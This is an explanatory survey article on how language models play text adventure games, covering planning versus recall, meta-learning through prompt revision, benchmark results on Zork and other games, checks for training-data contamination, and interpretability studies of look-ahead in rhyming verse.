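# Planning, learning from experience and self-revised prompts in language models that play text games

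## What is a text game, and what would count as planning or meta-learning in one?

A text game is a computer game that describes its world in words and takes typed commands. The genre became popular in the early 1980s with Infocom's *Zork*, in which the player starts in a field beside a white house and hunts for treasure underground. Machine-learning researchers became interested in text games because playing them requires reading, common sense, memory, exploration and planning all at once. Researchers now use them to test language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

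A language model can clearly read a game's descriptions and type commands. It is harder to tell whether the model plans its moves or repeats moves it has read about, whether it plays better after a failure because of that failure, and whether it can get better at learning from failures in general. These are different abilities, and a high score alone doesn't show that a model has any of them.

### How a game runs

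A text game proceeds in turns. The game prints a passage of text, called the observation, and the player types a command. A component called the parser interprets the command. The game then changes its internal state, prints a reply and sometimes adds to the score. An episode is one play from the starting state to victory, death or a step limit.

A step limit can stop a program long before the end of a game. In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) stopped their learning programs after 100 valid commands, so even a program that followed the 400-command walkthrough of *Zork I* would have been stopped a quarter of the way through. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) allows 500 steps.

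Even finding a command that does anything is difficult. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands. Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that the parser might accept 100 million of them, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. Some experimenters therefore give the player a list of the valid commands. This list is part of the harness, the program that feds the model observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. Harnesses also differ in memory. Phan and colleagues show the model the whole history of the game at every turn, while *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows it the last 16 observations. Because of such differences, scores from different harnesses don't measure the same thing.

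Much of the game's state is hidden from the player. The game replies "Taken." whether the player picks up a key or an apple, and it may describe a chest without mentioning that it is locked. The player can type "look" and "inventory" to learn more, but *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) points out that even these commands may not reveal the complete state.

The score is also an imperfect guide. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) report in *TextWorld* that points arrive about once every 10 to 20 steps on the best route through a typical game. One version of the classic game *Adventure* gives the player 36 points at the start, so three early programs tied on it. Phan and colleagues object that the built-in scores often reward exploration or replay rather than progress through the story, and they count completed checkpoints instead.

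### The main test suites

TextWorld, by Côté and colleagues, generates games and lets the experimenter set the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the quest. Jericho, by Hausknecht and colleagues, provides a single interface to games written by human authors. *TALES* (2025), a later collection of text adventures, lists 54 Jericho games. TextQuests consists of 25 of Infocom's classic commercial games, each of which can take a human player more than 30 hours.

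Other suites look less like adventures. ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), turns household chores into text games, with six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, in 120 rooms. In ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), the player carries out elementary-school science experiments in ten locations, with simulated heat, circuits and plant growth. It has 30 tasks in 7,200 variations. *MiniHack the Planet*, by Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021), introduced MiniHack, a kit for building small grid worlds out of the dungeon game NetHack. Because MiniHack wasn't designed as a text game, a harness must put the grid into words before a language model can play. Paglieri and colleagues gave their models a verbal description of the surroundings and a map drawn in keyboard characters.

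### The formal definition

The usual mathematical description of a text game is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present action. "Partially observable" means that the player does not see that state. Côté and colleagues write the process as (*S*, *T*, *A*, *Ω*, *O*, *R*, *γ*), and with whole commands as the actions the symbols mean the following:

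- *S* is the set of possible states. The state at turn *t*, *sₜ*, fixes where everything is and what condition it is in.
- *A* is the set of commands. The player issues *cₜ* at turn *t*.
- *T* gives the probability *T*(*sₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *cₜ*) that a command leads from one state to another. In most hand-written games one outcome is certain.
- *Ω* is the set of texts the game can print, and *O* gives the probability of each text, *oₜ*, given the state and the last command.
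- *R* is the reward function, which turns a state and a command into a reward *rₜ*, usually the change in the score.
- *γ*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The player aims to maximise the expected sum of *γᵗrₜ* over the episode. Its policy, *π*, is the rule it uses to pick commands. Because *oₜ* does not reveal *sₜ*, a good policy has to use the history or a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the game might be in. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, most of the uncertainty is about where objects are. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program for both suites that keeps a probability for each place an object might be, updates it when a search finds the object or fails to, and returns a ranked list of rooms when the player asks where the object is.

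### A lamp and a dark cellar

A very small game is enough to separate the ideas that matter. The player begins in a kitchen. A lamp stands on the table, and stairs lead down to a cellar. The cellar is dark. A player who arrives without a lit lamp sees nothing, and dies on the next turn unless that turn takes the player back upstairs. A player with a lit lamp sees a treasure; taking it earns 10 points and ends the game. The step limit is 20. (Darkness of this kind is a staple of the genre, and one of the things that stopped the programs of Hausknecht and colleagues once they went underground in *Zork I*.)

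The shortest solution is to take the lamp, light it, go down and take the treasure. The first three commands earn nothing.

A player that only reacts chooses each command from the latest observation. It goes down when it sees stairs, then gropes about in the dark and dies. Côté and colleagues hold that no "purely reactive controller" can solve text games in general, because the player must look for information and remember it. In a game as small as this one, a lucky set of reactions could be enough, but someone would have to supply them.

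A player that has read the solution can type the four commands from memory without needing to know what the lamp is for.

Planning is choosing an action because of its predicted consequences several steps ahead. Shridhar and colleagues describe it in people as imagining sequences of actions and scoring their chances of success. Suppose that *γ* is 0.9 and that the player, still in the kitchen, compares three courses of action:

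| Course of action | Turn on which the treasure comes | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lamp, light it, go down, take the treasure | 4th | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 |
| Go down, come straight back, then fetch the lamp and finish | 6th | 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 |
| Go down and search in the dark | never | 0 |

The planner takes the lamp because 7.29 is the largest number in the last column. It needs a world model to fill in that column. A world model is whatever a player uses to predict what an action will do, and it may be part of a neural network, a set of written notes, or a program.

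Suppose instead that the player is unsure whether the cellar is dark, but will leave at once if it is. Going straight down earns 10 × 0.9 = 9 if there is light and 5.90 if there is not, while fetching the lamp first earns 7.29 either way. Going straight down is then the better plan as long as the chance of darkness is below about 55 per cent. So a planner may reasonably walk into a dark cellar, and an observer who saw only that command might think the player was reacting rather than planning.

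It is more common to mistake recall for planning. Both can produce the same four commands, so telling them apart requires changing the game rather than reading a transcript. Suppose a note on the kitchen table now says that the cellar is full of gas, and there is an electric torch in the drawer. A player who repeats the remembered solution will cause an explosion, while a planner who has read the note will look for another light. Newly generated games serve the same purpose. Côté and colleagues tested programs on generated games that each program played only once, so that it could not memorise them. Wang and colleagues were concerned that a model may retrieve answers to science exam questions without understanding them, so they made the player carry out the experiment and kept some substances, animals and plants out of the training tasks.

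Recall and planning can overlap. A player who has read a hundred adventure stories will expect a lamp in a kitchen to be useful. The player is remembering how such games work, not this game's solution, and using that knowledge to predict what the cellar will be like is planning. But a player can have relevant knowledge and fail to act on it. Paglieri and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it correctly said this was dangerous when asked.

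A player can also look ahead without predicting anything. Jericho lets a program save the game, try a command, see what happens and restore the saved position, and TextQuests lets a model return to any earlier point in its session. A player that finds the lamp by dying in the cellar and rewinding has searched, perhaps well, but it used the game itself as its world model, so its success is only weak evidence that it can predict what its commands will do.

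### Learning, and learning to learn

Now suppose that the player dies in the cellar and the game starts again. The lamp is back on the table. Since nothing in the game has changed, any improvement must come from a change in the player. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *META-TTL*, write that change as

*πₖ₊₁* = *f*(*πₖ*, *Hₖ*)

Here *πₖ* is the policy in episode *k*, *Hₖ* is the record of all episodes through *k*, and *f* is the rule that produces a new policy from the old one and the record. The model that plays is the actor. Its policy depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and on its prompt, the text it reads before it acts. *f* can adjust the weights, so that "take lamp" becomes a more probable command in that kitchen, or it can leave them unchanged and add a line such as "light the lamp before going down to the cellar" to the system prompt, the actor's standing instructions.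 This second method is prompt revision, and the model that reads the record and writes the new instructions is the reflector. Actor and reflector may be the same model, as in Reflexion, an influential method from 2023.

Test-time learning is improvement over repeated episodes after training has ended. To show it, a player's expected score must rise in later episodes relative to that of a player whose policy stays the same. Eventually winning a game is not enough, because a player who learns nothing and wins one game in five by luck still has a 74 per cent chance of at least one win in six attempts (1 − 0.8⁶).

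In most such systems, a person writes *f* once and it never changes. The reflector's instructions might be to read the transcript, find the mistake and write some advice. The actor then learns in the ordinary sense, because its earlier experience in the cellar helps it do better there. But the procedure by which it learns stays the same, so the reflector is no better at drawing lessons after a thousand games than after one.

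Meta-learning improves *f* itself over many tasks, so that learning goes faster on the next one. Suppose *f* has an adjustable part, *φ*, and let *J*(*g*, *φ*) measure how well the actor does over a whole series of episodes of game *g* when *f* uses *φ*. Meta-learning searches for the *φ* that maximizes the average of *J* over a large collection of games. This involves two nested loops. The inner loop learns a single game over several episodes, and the outer loop compares whole courses of learning and adjusts *φ*. In Lou and colleagues' work, *φ* is the meta-prompt, a text that specifies how the reflector should revise the actor's instructions. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026), *φ* is the reflector's weights.

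In the cellar game, "light the lamp before going down" is a lesson about one game, so it belongs in *π*. "When the actor dies, name the cause and list every object it had passed by" is a lesson about how to draw lessons, so it belongs in *f* and might help just as well in a game about a river and a boat. The two are easy to confuse in practice. If every training game has a dark cellar, the outer loop can do well by producing a reflector that always writes "light the lamp", whatever the record contains. Shalev and colleagues recognised that a reflector could memorise one good prompt for a type of task and reproduce it at test time, so they tested their reflectors on types of task not used in training.

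Some researchers use "meta-learning" much more broadly. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. An actor that can still see the transcript of its death may light the lamp next time without a reflector telling it to. Lou and colleagues report the view that this ability is a form of "black-box meta-learning", citing the 2020 paper on GPT-3 by Brown and others. In this analogy, the original training on text is the outer loop, since every document has its own patterns and the network scores better by adapting to them as it reads. Reading one prompt is the inner loop. It is called black-box because nobody wrote down the update rule, which is somewhere in the weights.

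In this sense every modern language model is a product of meta-learning, so the term no longer distinguishes one system from another. The outer loop also rewarded predicting text, not playing better in episode six than in episode one. Lou and colleagues argue that improvement across episodes needs its own optimisation, which general language modelling does not provide. That is an empirical claim, and testing it requires the narrower sense of meta-learning, in which someone deliberately improves *f* to help later learning.

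### Five levels of generalisation

A lesson, or a skill at drawing lessons, may carry over a short way or a long way. It helps to fix five distances.

| Level | In the cellar game | In research |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The same instance again | The same kitchen, lamp and cellar | Repeated play of one Jericho game |
| 2. A new instance | The lamp is in the bedroom and the house has another plan | New rooms in ALFWorld, new substances in ScienceWorld |
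| 3. A new task type | The same sort of house, but the player must put out a fire | Practice on heating tasks in ALFWorld, then a test on cooling tasks |
| 4. A new environment | A grid dungeon with other commands and other rules | Practice in MiniHack, then a test in ALFWorld |
| 5. Work outside games | A customer's complaint | Practice in games, then a test on websites or in customer service |

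An unseen Jericho game is closest to level 3, though not an exact match. The interface and genre conventions stay the same, but the map, puzzles and goal all change.

Published labels do not always match these distances. The "unseen" test set of Shridhar and colleagues has the same six types of chore in unfamiliar rooms, which is level 2. Lou and colleagues call some of their tests "in-distribution". In Jericho that means the same games used to train the meta-prompt, and on websites it means new tasks on familiar sites. Their website and customer service tests are not level 5, because the training included tasks of both kinds. These tests show that the method works outside games, but they do not show whether a skill learned in games carries over.

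How far learning transfers also depends on what was learned. The advice to light the lamp helps a lot at level 1, somewhat at level 2 and not at all for someone answering complaints. A reflector that has learned to name the cause of a failure might in principle be useful at every level.

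## How far do language models get in text games, and how much of it is recall?

Language models did well early on at short, computer-generated games. Zhuo and Murata (2024), in *Utilizing GPT-4 to Solve TextWorld Commonsense Games Efficiently*, tested GPT-4 on 15 small games in which the player puts household objects where they belong, such as a dirty shirt in the washing machine. GPT-4 placed every object correctly in the ten easy and medium games and earned 70 per cent of the available points in the five hard ones, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier program. The harness helped by listing the valid commands at each turn and flagging when an object was in the wrong place.

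Models do much worse at games that people wrote for other people, which are longer and odder than generated games. The current version of *TALES* covers 122 games and 76 model configurations. The models score well on the generated games, but in 100 steps even the best of them earn less than 25 per cent of the available points on the 54 Jericho games. That limit leaves a player without a walkthrough little room to explore, since walkthroughs of these games average 87 steps and a few games need more than 500. TextQuests allows 500 steps per game.

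### TextQuests with and without hints

Phan and colleagues ran each model through the 25 Infocom games both with and without the complete text of Infocom's official hint booklets, called InvisiClues, in the prompt. Both prompts named the game and included the text of the printed items that came in the box, because some puzzles depend on them. A model's progress in a game is the largest share of the checkpoints it had completed at any point in the run, so returning to an earlier position never lowers it. The overall score is the average progress over the 25 games.

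| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Games finished without hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 0 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 |

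No model finished a game without hints. Allowing 800 steps instead of 500 made little difference. GPT-5's score rose from 37.8 to 41.2 per cent without hints and from 70.0 to 74.7 per cent with them. Letting models return to earlier turns, a mild form of search, helped more. It raised scores by more than 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 points for the weaker Grok 3 mini.

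The booklets give hints in tiers, from vague to fairly explicit, rather than walkthroughs. For the dam in *Zork I*, the hints reveal first that the bolt turns, then that turning it takes the wrench, then that the control panel has to be active. The player still has to find the wrench, work out how to activate the panel and get to the dam alive.

GPT-5 nearly doubled its progress when it had the hint booklets. It could carry out many of the solutions once it had a hint, which means it had often been stuck because it didn't know what to do. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained only about one point from the same booklets, so a hint is of little use to a model that can't connect it to its current situation.

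From a booklet, a player learns that a puzzle exists, which objects matter and part of the solution, without using steps to find all this out. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so the 32-point gap doesn't measure how badly GPT-5 plans. Missing information wasn't the only problem either, because GPT-5 still failed to finish 20 of the 25 games when it had every hint.

### How the models fail

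Phan and colleagues describe some failures in which models did not use what they had already seen. In *Zork I*, models recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. Models also wrongly recalled picking up objects they had never taken, and they walked in circles. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had typed on the way up. Phan and colleagues also report that every leading model struggled in the maze in *Zork I*.

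The harness had kept the whole history in the prompt, including the facts about the matchbook and the cliff. That history could exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and as it grew, the models became more likely to repeat old commands than to form a new plan. Storing a record is evidently not enough, because the player also has to find the relevant line and use it to work out where things are now.

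*TALES* offers a way to count such errors automatically. One detector flags a player who keeps repeating a command word for word after the game has rejected it. Another checks each command against the game's true state and flags any reference to an object out of reach, whether it never existed, has disappeared, or is in a room the player has left. Bad strategy is harder to detect, because twenty steps without progress may be aimless wandering or sensible exploration, depending on what the player already knows, and nobody can inspect everything a model learned in training.

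The same suite includes a simple game, Simon Says, in which the player repeats commands. In one version, the list of commands is shown only at the start. Scores on Simon Says correlate at 0.79 with scores on the whole suite. This is consistent with models losing track of where they are in a long history, though better models may do better at both for unrelated reasons.

### Zork I in 2026

Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, tested newer models on *Zork I* alone. The study, from February, used Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 with two amounts of thinking, and Gemini 3. Each model played with a short prompt and with a long one based on the game's manual, five times each, for up to 500 moves. (Gerrits gives a total of 40 runs, although six configurations with two prompts would make 60.)

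The models earned about 10 per cent of the 350 points on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 points. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a visible difference to the scores, but with five runs per setting, only a large effect would have been visible.

The transcripts contain the same kinds of error as those in TextQuests. ChatGPT returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern in the maze to mark the way and later walked into a dark area without a light. In another run, Claude left its treasures behind to fit up a chimney and reached the trophy case, where treasures earn points, with nothing to put in it. It then went back down through a trap door that had already locked behind it once.

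The 10 per cent and GPT-5's 37.8 per cent were measured differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that models had got worse. Gerrits used the game's own score, and a run ended when the player died. Phan and colleagues counted checkpoints, averaged the results over 25 games and let the player undo a death.

Gerrits suggests that the failures may reflect a difference in kind between how models process information and how people understand things. The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. It covers one game and has no human players for comparison, as Gerrits acknowledges, and *Zork I* is hard for people too. Aiken (2026), in *zork-bench*, reports an informal session in which newcomers to *Zork* played for an hour. They got no further than the models did, and Claude Sonnet outperformed them. This suggests that people can also score low in the opening hours of *Zork*, but it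 is little evidence of how far a patient beginner would get, because people used to spend much longer than an hour on the game.

### Later and less famous games

*Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, a 2025 post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, tested 17 models on *9:05*, *Lockout*, *Dreamhold* and *Lost Pig*, all interactive fiction from after the Infocom era. For each game, the blogger listed small achievements near the start and counted how many a model earned within a turn limit. In *9:05*, which follows an office worker's morning, the model had 40 turns to do things such as answer the phone, shower, put on clean clothes and unlock the car.

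Grok 4 earned 86 per cent of the achievements in *9:05* but only 15 per cent in *Lockout*. The best results were 30 per cent in *Lockout*, 53 per cent in *Lost Pig* and 60 per cent in *Dreamhold*. These percentages cover only the opening of each game. In some of the games, 100 per cent was out of reach because the list includes achievements on branches that no single run could combine.

The blogger then had Gemini 2.5 Flash play each game six more times. Its scores ranged from 40 to 46 per cent in *Lost Pig*, from 53 to 86 per cent in *9:05* and from 0 to 71 per cent in another game, *So Far*. Most of the gaps between the leading models in the original table are smaller than this variation, so the table can be used to tell strong models from very weak ones but not to rank the strong ones. Other tests that run each game only once, as is common because runs cost money, have the same problem.

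Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)*, from December 2025, replaced the turn limit with a budget of roughly 15 cents a run and used at least 18 runs per model over nine games. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest, partly because they are cheap and so got more turns. When the blogger varied the budget for Gemini 3 Flash, its achievements rose with the logarithm of the number of turns, so going from 50 turns to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. This pattern would explain why 300 extra steps added so little in TextQuests.

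### What 2026 models have done

The TextQuests figures above are from 2025 and predate Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, as well as all 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The group behind TextQuests now includes text adventures in a public ranking of new models, but the announcement in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranks models by their average over five tests, so readers can't tell how well each model did on the adventures. The newest models in the *Zork* study are Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The evidence on stronger models comes from other games.

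One of these is a ten-room dungeon that a blogger wrote in April 2026 as a private test. The player needs three keys to escape. The hardest puzzle is a room that rotates when the player turns a crank two rooms away, so the player has to act in one place and look for the effect in another. In June, derekjames reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that models were still failing. Claude Fable 5 later solved the rotating room in two of three trials but didn't complete the dungeon. In August, derekjames reported in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* that Claude Opus 5 had escaped in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect player.

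The harness gave the model a map to fill in and a diagram of causes and effects, and made it state and revise its hypotheses at every step. The author had developed this harness over four months on the same dungeon and had adjusted it again the night before the successful run. It is therefore unclear how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the harness, and one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Still, the model succeeded at a game that every earlier model the author tried had failed.

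Another new game, *TextCraft* (November 2026), gives a clearer comparison of models. It is a text-based strategy game in which models play against one another. Its designers also asked the models 200 questions about positions from recorded games, such as how many soldiers the player has or which unit can attack a given enemy.

| Model | Quiz score (%) | Wins in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 96 |
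| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 66 |

All four models read the positions almost perfectly, so the differences in their results must come from how they use that information. However, a model wins here by beating another model rather than by reaching a fixed end point, as in *Zork*.

### Checking for recall

*Zork* has circulated for over four decades, and maps, hint books and full walkthroughs of it are online. Much the same is true of the other Infocom games. When test material is in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. A contaminated model may score well by remembering the answers, and researchers have tried several ways to detect this.

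The simplest way to check whether a model recalls a game is to ask it about the game. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) describes asking ChatGPT for the walkthrough of *Zork I*. ChatGPT identified the game and vaguely recalled its locations and objects, but its answer showed that the full walkthrough was either missing from its training data or not memorised. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test on graphical adventure games, asked two models about specific situations in the games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of previous exposure to them. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination and invented material in 3 answers out of 10. In one case it gave the right action when asked but didn't take it when playing. GPT-4o also played worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall.

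So an interview can overstate or understate how much a model relies on recall. A model may state a solution but not use it in play, or it may fail to recite a walkthrough but still type the right command when a familiar room description appears. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared memory with results by having models put shuffled pictures from the first level of *Super Mario Bros* in order. A few did moderately well, but the models' scores on this task did not significantly correlate with their rankings in the game, so there is no clear sign that this sort of memory decided the ranking.

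Researchers can also choose games that few people have written about. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) compares two official Pokémon games with two fan-made modifications of official games. All four have similar rules and vocabulary, but much more has been written online about the official pair. On 100 factual questions per game, every model did much better on the official pair, and the gaps between models were much smaller on the fan-made pair. A ranking based on famous games may therefore partly reflect which models know more about them. However, the questions tested knowledge of the games, not the ability to play them. Epoch AI takes a similar approach with the card game *Earthborne Rangers*.

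Text adventures vary in how obscure they are, and obscurity is easy to confuse with difficulty. Grok 4 did far better in *9:05* than in *Plundered Hearts*, a more famous Infocom game in which it earned 28 per cent of the achievements. This is more likely because *9:05* has an easier opening than because fame hurts performance. Comparing scores on famous and obscure games is evidence about recall only if the games are otherwise alike, as the Pokémon games nearly were.

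A model can't recall the solution to a newly written game. The ten-room dungeon is the best example, because its author also checked that the harness hadn't leaked hints to the model. Claude Opus 5 wasted seven turns on three wrong hypotheses about a magnifying glass and almost left behind the lantern it needed, which a player reciting a solution wouldn't do. Claude could still draw on general knowledge of keys, cranks and locked doors, as a human player would. Entropic Thoughts' December test also included a game by the blogger and four others from the same competition. It reports only combined scores, which don't show whether models did worse on these five games than on older ones.

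Finally, an experimenter can disguise a famous game. In the Loud Room in *Zork I*, noise prevents the player from doing anything useful, and the solution is to type "echo". Aiken noticed that some models do this as soon as they enter, without taking any steps to discover it. Aiken's harness can therefore change the facts of the game, so that the jewelled egg in a tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. When Aiken described the method in April 2026, scores on disguised games were not yet available.

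### Why a low score proves little

Gerrits concedes that the models may have read walkthroughs but thinks their poor scores suggest "little to no contamination". The scores do rule out, barring bad luck in a fight, that any model had memorised the *Zork I* walkthrough and could follow it. The walkthrough's roughly 400 commands fit into 500 moves, so such a model should have come close to full marks, and none did.

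But a model can have read a walkthrough and still play badly. In *FlashAdventure*, GPT-4o had an answer and didn't act on it. A remembered list of commands also stops working once the player is in the wrong room or has left the lantern behind, and these models do lose track of such things. In a comment under the *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* post, the author suggests two more reasons. Walkthroughs may be too rare in the training data for a model to remember them, or a model may struggle to turn a description of someone else's play into commands of its own.

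A low score is weak evidence against contamination if contaminated and uncontaminated models would both usually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no knowledge of *Zork* would score this low 95% of the time, and a model trained on walkthroughs would do so 80% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the low score reduces the probability of contamination only from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%.

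A low total also doesn't show how the points were earned. Claude may have earned its 75 points by reasoning, or by half-remembering solutions to a few early puzzles. One transcript hints at memory. On entering the maze, Claude remarks that the maze in *Zork I* "has a specific solution", and then proposes to drop objects and try directions one after another. Gerrits points out that the remark is odd, since every maze has a solution and a player who knew this one wouldn't need to experiment. Claude probably remembered that a solution existed but not what it was.

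In TextQuests, adding the InvisiClues hints to the prompt raised GPT-5's score by 32 points, from 37.8 per cent. The hints are as old as the games and copies are online, but the gain would have been small if GPT-5 had already been able to recall them in full and use them. Partial memories may still have contributed to the 37.8 per cent it scored without the hints, since the prompt gave the title of each game.

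These results don't show what share of a score is recall. The direct way to estimate it would be to have the same model play the original game and a disguised version many times in the same harness, then subtract the disguised version's average score from the original's. That difference could understate recall, because new names leave the map and the order of the puzzles unchanged, and a model could still benefit from remembering them. A disguise can also remove useful clues. A nest in a tree is a sensible place to look for an egg, but nothing about a mushroom suggests gold, so a player who reasons well and remembers nothing might still do worse in the disguised game.

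## Do the models look ahead before they act?

A language model that isn't recalling a solution may still be reacting rather than planning. If it does look ahead, this could happen in three places. The network might look ahead internally, in its computation between reading an observation and producing the first word of a command. The model might write out a plan before giving a command. Or a search program around the model might try out sequences of commands, with the model only suggesting which to try.

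Silent look-ahead, written reasoning and search programs call for different evidence. To show silent look-ahead, researchers have to find a representation of something that hasn't happened yet and show that changing it changes the steps before it. Written reasoning may have no effect on what the model does, so researchers have to show that it does, and that it works on unfamiliar problems. A search program looks ahead by design, so researchers have to show how much the search adds and whether the predictions come from the model or from the game.

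### Inside the network

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a particular fact from them. If a simple probe succeeds on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contained that information in an accessible form.

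Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, collected 4,000 transcripts of play from 79 worlds generated with TextWorld and trained two language models, BART and T5, to continue them. They then froze the models and trained a probe to classify statements such as "the chest is open" or "the key is in the chest" as true, false or still unknown at the end of a transcript.

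On transcripts from other worlds, the probe on T5 got everything right for 96.9 per cent of objects and pairs of objects, and it recovered the complete state of the game 53.8 per cent of the time. The second figure is lower because one mistake makes the whole state wrong. If each state had twenty independent items, for example, 96.9 per cent accuracy on each would recover about 53 per cent of states (0.969²⁰). Assuming that nothing had changed since the start recovered only 9.7 per cent of states, and a probe on a network with random weights recovered 11.3 per cent. A probe on a T5 that had never trained on TextWorld transcripts still recovered 38.9 per cent, so ordinary training on text accounted for much of the ability.

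A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. To test for use, Li and colleagues edited the activations of models reading Alchemy, a set of texts about pouring coloured liquids between beakers. They did not run this test on TextWorld. They gave the model one text in which someone drains the first beaker and another in which someone drains the second, then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the model now tended to write as if they were. After the edit, 75.4 per cent of the instructions T5 generated made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unedited texts.

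So even a model from 2021 kept track of a simple situation and, at least with the beakers, relied on what it had tracked. Planning requires this, but it also requires representing a situation that doesn't exist yet. In the cellar game, a model could keep perfect track of the unlit lamp on the kitchen table and still go down to the cellar without a light. To plan, it must also represent the player in the cellar with a lit lamp, and type "take lamp" because of that representation.

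#### Rhymes chosen in advance

Most of the evidence for silent look-ahead comes from verse, because a writer can choose a rhyme several words ahead. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings in *What's the plan?*. Before the model wrote the second line, its activations at the line break already contained components that represented "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the earlier words changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a component for "green", the model ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

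This is close to what planning a move would require, since the chosen ending shaped the words before it. But as Maar and colleagues point out, the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, whose weights outsiders cannot examine. Three studies from 2026 looked for the same behavior in models with public weights.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, begin with a definition. Suppose a model has read *n* words or word pieces. It is planning silently if it has a representation of some target *t* that meets two conditions:

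- The representation causes the model to produce *t* at a later position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1. They call this forward planning.
- The same representation causes the model to produce words in between that make *t* fit. They call this backward planning.

The definition excludes cases in which a probe only predicts what the model will write later. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its output far ahead even though the model needs no plan. The second condition is the one that matters for games, where taking the lamp prepares for lighting the cellar later, just as writing "like a starving" prepares for "rabbit".

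Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. In the simplest task, the model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", it must already represent the word "accountant". Only the largest model got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the models that succeeded, components for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these components to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it more likely.

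That is looking ahead by one word, and the same models did much less of it over a whole line of verse. The largest rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When the experimenters replaced the stored rhyme sound with another, the model ended on the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, so the first condition held to some extent. But the words it wrote before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model starts the second line with little planning and takes the sound it has to match from the first line only as it nears the end. They did find signs of planning over short phrases, such as a component for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

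Maar and colleagues are more optimistic, and call implicit planning a "universal mechanism" after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model towards a rhyme, they averaged the activations for lines ending in that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single word. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also showed each model its own second line with the last word missing and the first line removed. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. However, a shared subject could produce part of that effect, because a line about a bird leads naturally to singing even when no rhyme is needed.

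The disagreement depends largely on where the experimenter intervenes. Maar and colleagues steered at either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better. But steering at the last word would also change the rhyme in a model that doesn't plan ahead and only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two positions separately in models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But swapping the activations there affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. In the others it had almost no effect, and they relied throughout on the last word of the first line.

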